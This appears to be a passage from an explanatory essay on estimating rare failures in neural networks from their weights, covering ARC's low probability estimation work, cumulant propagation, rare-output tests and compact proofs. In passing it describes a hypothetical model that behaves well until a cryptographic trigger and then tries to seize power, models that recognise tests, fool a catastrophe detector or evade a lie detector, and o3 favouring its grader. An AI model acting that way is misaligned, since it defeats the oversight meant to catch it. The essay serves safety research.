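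Predictions like these are causal claims that researchers can test on small models before relying on them for large ones, much as aircraft engineers start with small samples of material. The early results are mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from later in a training run more often followed their grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or developers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in size and training, so the results may both be correct. To be useful for assurance, a theory would have to predict the difference in results from the training process. Even then, it could track only traits that someone had thought to measure.

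## Estimating rare failures from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, wants to calculate the probability of a rare failure from a network's weights, a problem it calls low probability estimation. This is the most direct attempt so far to do for neural networks what fault trees do for power stations. Engineers draw fault trees by hand, but ARC wants an algorithm that finds the corresponding structure inside a network and does the calculation, even if no person could follow it. Its researchers have good results for networks with random weights, but not yet for trained ones.

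### Three rare conditions

ARC starts from a catastrophe detector, a program that examines a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The quantity to estimate is how often the detector returns 1 when the inputs come from a given distribution. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose researchers find, by studying the detector, that it returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Suppose they also find, by studying the model and its inputs, that the conditions are independent. If each condition holds once in a million outputs, the probability of a catastrophe is

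P = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

In a fault tree, this would be an AND gate with three inputs. Testers can measure each condition with about a million samples, or three million in all, while observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

Three million samples, a million for each condition, is the bare minimum. Testers have a 37% chance of never seeing a one-in-a-million condition in a million samples, so they would see all three conditions only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, they would estimate the product of the three probabilities as zero. With 300 million samples, they would know each probability to within about 10% and the product to within about 17%. Direct sampling would need more than 10¹⁹ samples to estimate the product that precisely.

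The saving comes from independence, so a shared cause can ruin the estimate. In the beta-factor model, some fraction of each condition's occurrences come from a cause that produces all three:

| Share of occurrences with a shared cause | Probability of catastrophe | Compared with 10⁻¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁸ | Same |
| One in a trillion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 times higher |
| One in a million | 10⁻¹² | A million times higher |
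| One in a hundred | 10⁻⁸ | 10 billion times higher |

In 300 million samples, testers would probably notice the last case, because all three conditions would occur together about three times. They could not tell the other cases apart, so the evidence for independence has to come from the network's structure. Without that evidence, a figure of 10⁻¹⁸ deserves the same distrust as the calculated probabilities below 10⁻⁹ that NASA's fault tree handbook calls fictitious.

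ARC illustrates a shared cause with the logic circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), in which each x is independently true half the time. The circuit is true only when all three inputs are, which is 1/8 of the time. Multiplying the brackets' separate probabilities, 1/4 each, would give 1/16 because it counts x₂ twice. An analyst who counted a shared power supply as two separate ones would make the same mistake. An algorithm can find the repeated input by reading the circuit, without running it.

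### What "mechanistic" means

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of a mechanistic estimate. Loosely, the estimate has to follow from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) applies this rule to a network's components as well. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic method must not rely on the assumption that they are correlated in general.

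A network that takes 20 bits as input has 1,048,576 possible inputs. Suppose a rough calculation from its weights suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it applies the 100 results only to the inputs tested and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest.

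This looks perverse, and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong if the network does always output 1. ARC answers that there would then be a short explanation for this, which the estimator should receive. The rule makes more sense for a model that may recognise tests, because a mechanistic estimator would not count the tests it passed as evidence about other inputs.

ARC's explanations are meant for an algorithm to use, and one might be as long as the list of the network's weights and just as unreadable. Most interpretability researchers aim for a partial understanding that people can use, in terms of features and circuits, whereas ARC aims for a complete explanation that people may not understand. Nobody could then check it for a missing branch, as outside experts did with the *Reactor Safety Study*.

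### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing, provided the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the network.

To state this in symbols, let M be a network with weights θ, and let x be a random input. Let c be a randomly chosen question about the network's behaviour, π the explanation, and G the estimator. The number ε sets the accuracy. Sampling would run the network on 1/ε² inputs and average the results, so G may take about that long too. Its error must satisfy

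E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

E is an average and Var is a variance, with the subscript showing what varies. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the error that sampling would have. The explanation must not be much longer than the weights. The estimator has to handle a random question c because otherwise π could contain the answer.

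ARC defends the principle by arguing that any surprising behaviour must have a reason. Suppose a program with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, when a rough calculation suggests 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. One possible reason for it is that only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, 49% of their combinations give a 1. If an estimator is given the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, it can run all 1,024 combinations of the first ten and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work.

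But for rare failures, an estimator needs to do better than match sampling. If a failure has probability p, the squared error of an average over N samples is about p/N. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N, so it would meet the standard while providing no information about the risk. ARC hopes that a method good enough to match sampling on every network will greatly outperform it on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. Both the principle and this hope are unproven.

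### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC's most successful method, cumulant propagation, describes the whole distribution of inputs with numbers called cumulants and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any particular input. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants, which are all zero for a bell curve, measure how far the distribution departs from one.

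A toy network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two neurons in the first layer compute 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. Each outputs its result if positive and zero otherwise, like the neurons in the collision-avoidance networks. A final neuron subtracts the second output from the first and applies the same cutoff. The task is to find the final neuron's average output.

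1. Before the cutoff, each sum in the first layer has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Because the neurons share both inputs, their sums have a covariance of 0.96.
2. After the cutoff, each output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Their covariance is 0.32.
3. The difference between the outputs has mean 0 and a variance of about 0.04.
4. If that difference followed a bell curve, its average after the final cutoff would be 0.077.

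The exact answer is 0.056. Treating the two neurons as independent would have given a much worse estimate:

| What the calculation tracks | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.33 |
| Means, variances and covariances | 0.077 |
| Exact answer | 0.056 |

The remaining error after including covariances arises because the difference does not follow a bell curve. Both neurons output zero about 45% of the time, so their difference is exactly zero that often. Third- and higher-order cumulants describe departures from a bell curve, so tracking them can improve the estimate, but there are many more of them. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 different second-order cumulants and nearly 3 million third-order ones.

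### Results for random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied an improved form of this method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs followed a bell curve. The team measured the method's errors against nearly exact answers, which they got by running each network on about 17 billion inputs.

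For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for small errors and a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers networks in which a polynomial replaces the cutoff, but the experiments used the ordinary cutoff.

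Wide random networks suit the method because each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so the sums stay close to a bell curve. But without two adjustments, mainly for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider.

The rare-event test was to estimate how often a network's final value exceeded 3. This resembles calculating load and strength for a structure, except that the average, spread and shape of the distribution all come from the weights. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 samples, which is too few to reliably estimate probabilities below 1 in 5,695. Yet its typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, around 2 × 10⁻⁶. Sampling would need about six million runs to match this accuracy. The method was better than every alternative tested until the probabilities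 were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

This is the clearest demonstration so far that a calculation from a network's weights can measure events too rare for sampling to measure with the same amount of computation. But it is still far from estimating the chance of a dangerous failure in a useful model. The errors are averages over many random networks, so they do not bound the error for any particular network. The advantage over sampling also shrinks with depth, from about a thousandfold with two hidden layers to ten- to a hundredfold with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer than sampling on a real computer, because the team has not optimised them for the hardware.

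The largest limitation is that the weights are random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the low orders would miss them. A failure that occurs only when three unrelated features appear together involves this kind of high-order relation. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training worked, but slightly less efficiently than the ordinary method, perhaps because the weights stopped being random as training went on.

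The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since teamed up with the competition platform AIcrowd to run the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest for better algorithms. The contest also concerns random networks.

### Tests on small trained transformers

ARC had tried trained networks first. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. They gave each model random strings of word fragments from eight distributions, such as English words or Python code, and estimated how likely it was to choose a particular fragment next. They picked fragments with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have returned zero.

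The strongest methods used importance sampling, in which testers choose inputs that are likely to cause the failure and then correct the estimate for that choice. Suppose a model fails on 10% of inputs that contain a certain word, and the word appears in one input out of a million. A tester puts the word into half of 1,000 test inputs and sees about 50 failures. The word is 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as only 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimate is 50/500,000 failures in 1,000 inputs, or 10⁻⁷ per input, which matches the true rate of 10% of one in a million.

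The method closest to ARC's approach splits the last layer's activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. The tester can then combine each first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. The two parts also may not be independent, because uncorrelated quantities can still reach extreme values together.

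Wu and Hilton nevertheless preferred to develop methods of this second kind, because importance sampling works only if the tester can find inputs that cause the failure. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. But anyone who knows that the function behaves as if it were random can estimate the probability as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding such an input. After these tests, the team moved to simpler networks with random weights, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

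In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu re-examined the same transformers in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They pointed out that the earlier comparison had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest fragments. The method that assumed independence tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

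The paper's own method starts with a large set of simulated activations and works in rounds. Each round keeps the activations that come closest to producing the chosen fragment and makes varied copies of them, and the next round applies a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so nine rounds that each keep a tenth give 10⁻⁹. The rounds don't have to be independent, because each fraction estimates a probability given the earlier rounds, as with the branches along a path through an event tree.

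The new method was at least as accurate as any other when the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the method that assumed independence did better because it mostly overestimated. A regulator would also prefer an overestimate, but could rely on it only if the method never underestimated. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as estimates, not certified bounds. The simulated activations come from a fitted curve, and some estimates were far too low where the curve's tails were wrong.

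Even checking such estimates is difficult at these probabilities. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion samples, in which an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times, so its reference value is uncertain by about 48%.

Sampling methods can already handle much larger models, including those people use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. For some questions, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. The researchers steer the model to make it unsafe, collect harmful answers from the unsafe version, and calculate how likely the original model is to give each one. The estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original can give.

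### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left with serious doubts about its plan. One is about correlations that exist in the world but not in the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Studying the weights cannot reveal how often people write such prompts. If testers see each property twice in 10,000 prompts and the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But an unkind prompt may well be untrue too. If 1% of the extremely unkind prompts had all three properties, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 250,000 times higher.

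In 2026 the Alignment Research Center answered that researchers can learn about the inputs by ordinary sampling. Only the model needs a mechanistic analysis, because training has shaped its weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the world's prompts that way. This division is reasonable and resembles nuclear practice, in which analysts take the frequency of floods from historical records and the effects of a flood from the plant's design. It still requires data. Showing that fewer than one prompt in a billion combines the three properties would take a sample of 3 billion prompts without a case, and future prompts would have to resemble the sample. Checking that many prompts would still be easier than running the model on all of them and judging its answers.

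Another objection is that a model might fail only in response to a cue that random inputs almost never contain. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge because its two prime factors are so hard to find. A model could behave well until it sees those factors, which someone may eventually find, and then try to seize power. But a random guess at the factors would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. The failure probability on random inputs would therefore be so small that training the model to reduce it would have no effect, even if the estimate were perfectly accurate.

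ARC acknowledges this problem. It wants to average over inputs that researchers can describe but not produce, such as "the prime factors of RSA-2048". Matolcsi knew of no proposed way to do this. The difficulty also applies to less extreme examples, because a cue that has a low probability per random input can still be likely to appear at some point.

Matolcsi's deepest doubt concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data, and the weights contain no further reason. An estimator must therefore accept some facts as given. But if it can also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, the estimate is worthless, because a deceptive model would satisfy that rule in tests. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could separate the facts an estimator may accept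 from those it must explain. An algorithm required to explain everything could also waste effort trying to derive gravity from the facts that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, even if the model had only memorised both.

ARC's reply in 2026 was bolder than its earlier position. It now holds that everything about a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only facts about the outside data can be taken as given. Simple facts are preferable. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so it would not count as a basic fact. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this position is demanding, since it implies that researchers should be able to estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

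The reply makes the programme clearer and easier to test, but no easier to carry out. Matolcsi asks how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least a hundred words ending with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless ways. If the model can search the internet, the estimate also depends on what it finds there.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, thinks it very likely that such behaviour has an explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding it is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

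### Following structure as training creates it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step is to update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. Researchers would detect new structure as training adds it and turn it into advice for the estimator. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model to reduce that probability.

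Studying only the finished weights might not work. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If training hid a network's structure that well, researchers might be able to find it only from a record of how it arose.

The advice could be a compressed description of the network. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games, has many weights, but a short program could in principle recreate them from the rules of the games, the training method and a list of random numbers. Running that program would mean training AlphaZero again, so useful advice would have to be longer but quicker to use.

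In 2025, ARC made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer was trained. In 2026 it still did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and said that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". The work on random networks shows that the calculation can work once the structure is known. For trained networks, finding the structure is most of the problem. Reactor analysts faced a similar problem when they had to discover which failures could combine.

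Training a model to lower its estimated risk may make it safer, but it may also lower the estimate without lowering the risk, just as a model trained against a lie detector may learn to evade it. A sufficiently clever model might also fool the catastrophe detector. ARC hopes to recognise outputs that look good for an unusual reason, but it has not yet turned that idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

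### Compact proofs

A proof would provide the guarantee that ARC's estimates lack. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, proves lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer. Someone who understands how the model finds the largest number can write a much shorter proof that covers many inputs at once.

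The proofs also test how well an explanation describes the model. A short proof based on a faithful explanation can guarantee an accuracy close to the model's true accuracy, but the guaranteed accuracy will be much lower if the explanation misses something important. Most interpretability researchers test their explanations on examples, whereas these proofs cover every input to the task.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never fits the weights perfectly, and a proof has to assume that all the small discrepancies push the answer in the worst direction. Suppose 100 discrepancies can each change a score by up to 0.01. A proof must allow for a total change of 1. If the discrepancies were independent and equally likely to push either way, the total would typically be about 0.1 or less. A larger model has more discrepancies and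 more layers in which they can build up, so the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case, as ARC does when it presumes that quantities are independent unless it finds a reason to think otherwise. This gives the smaller figure of 0.1 but no guarantee, because training may have aligned the discrepancies. The proofs so far cover only single-layer transformers on a toy task. Even a proof that a model is right 99.9% of the time would limit its failure rate only to one in a thousand, which testers could show with about 3,000 failure-free trials.
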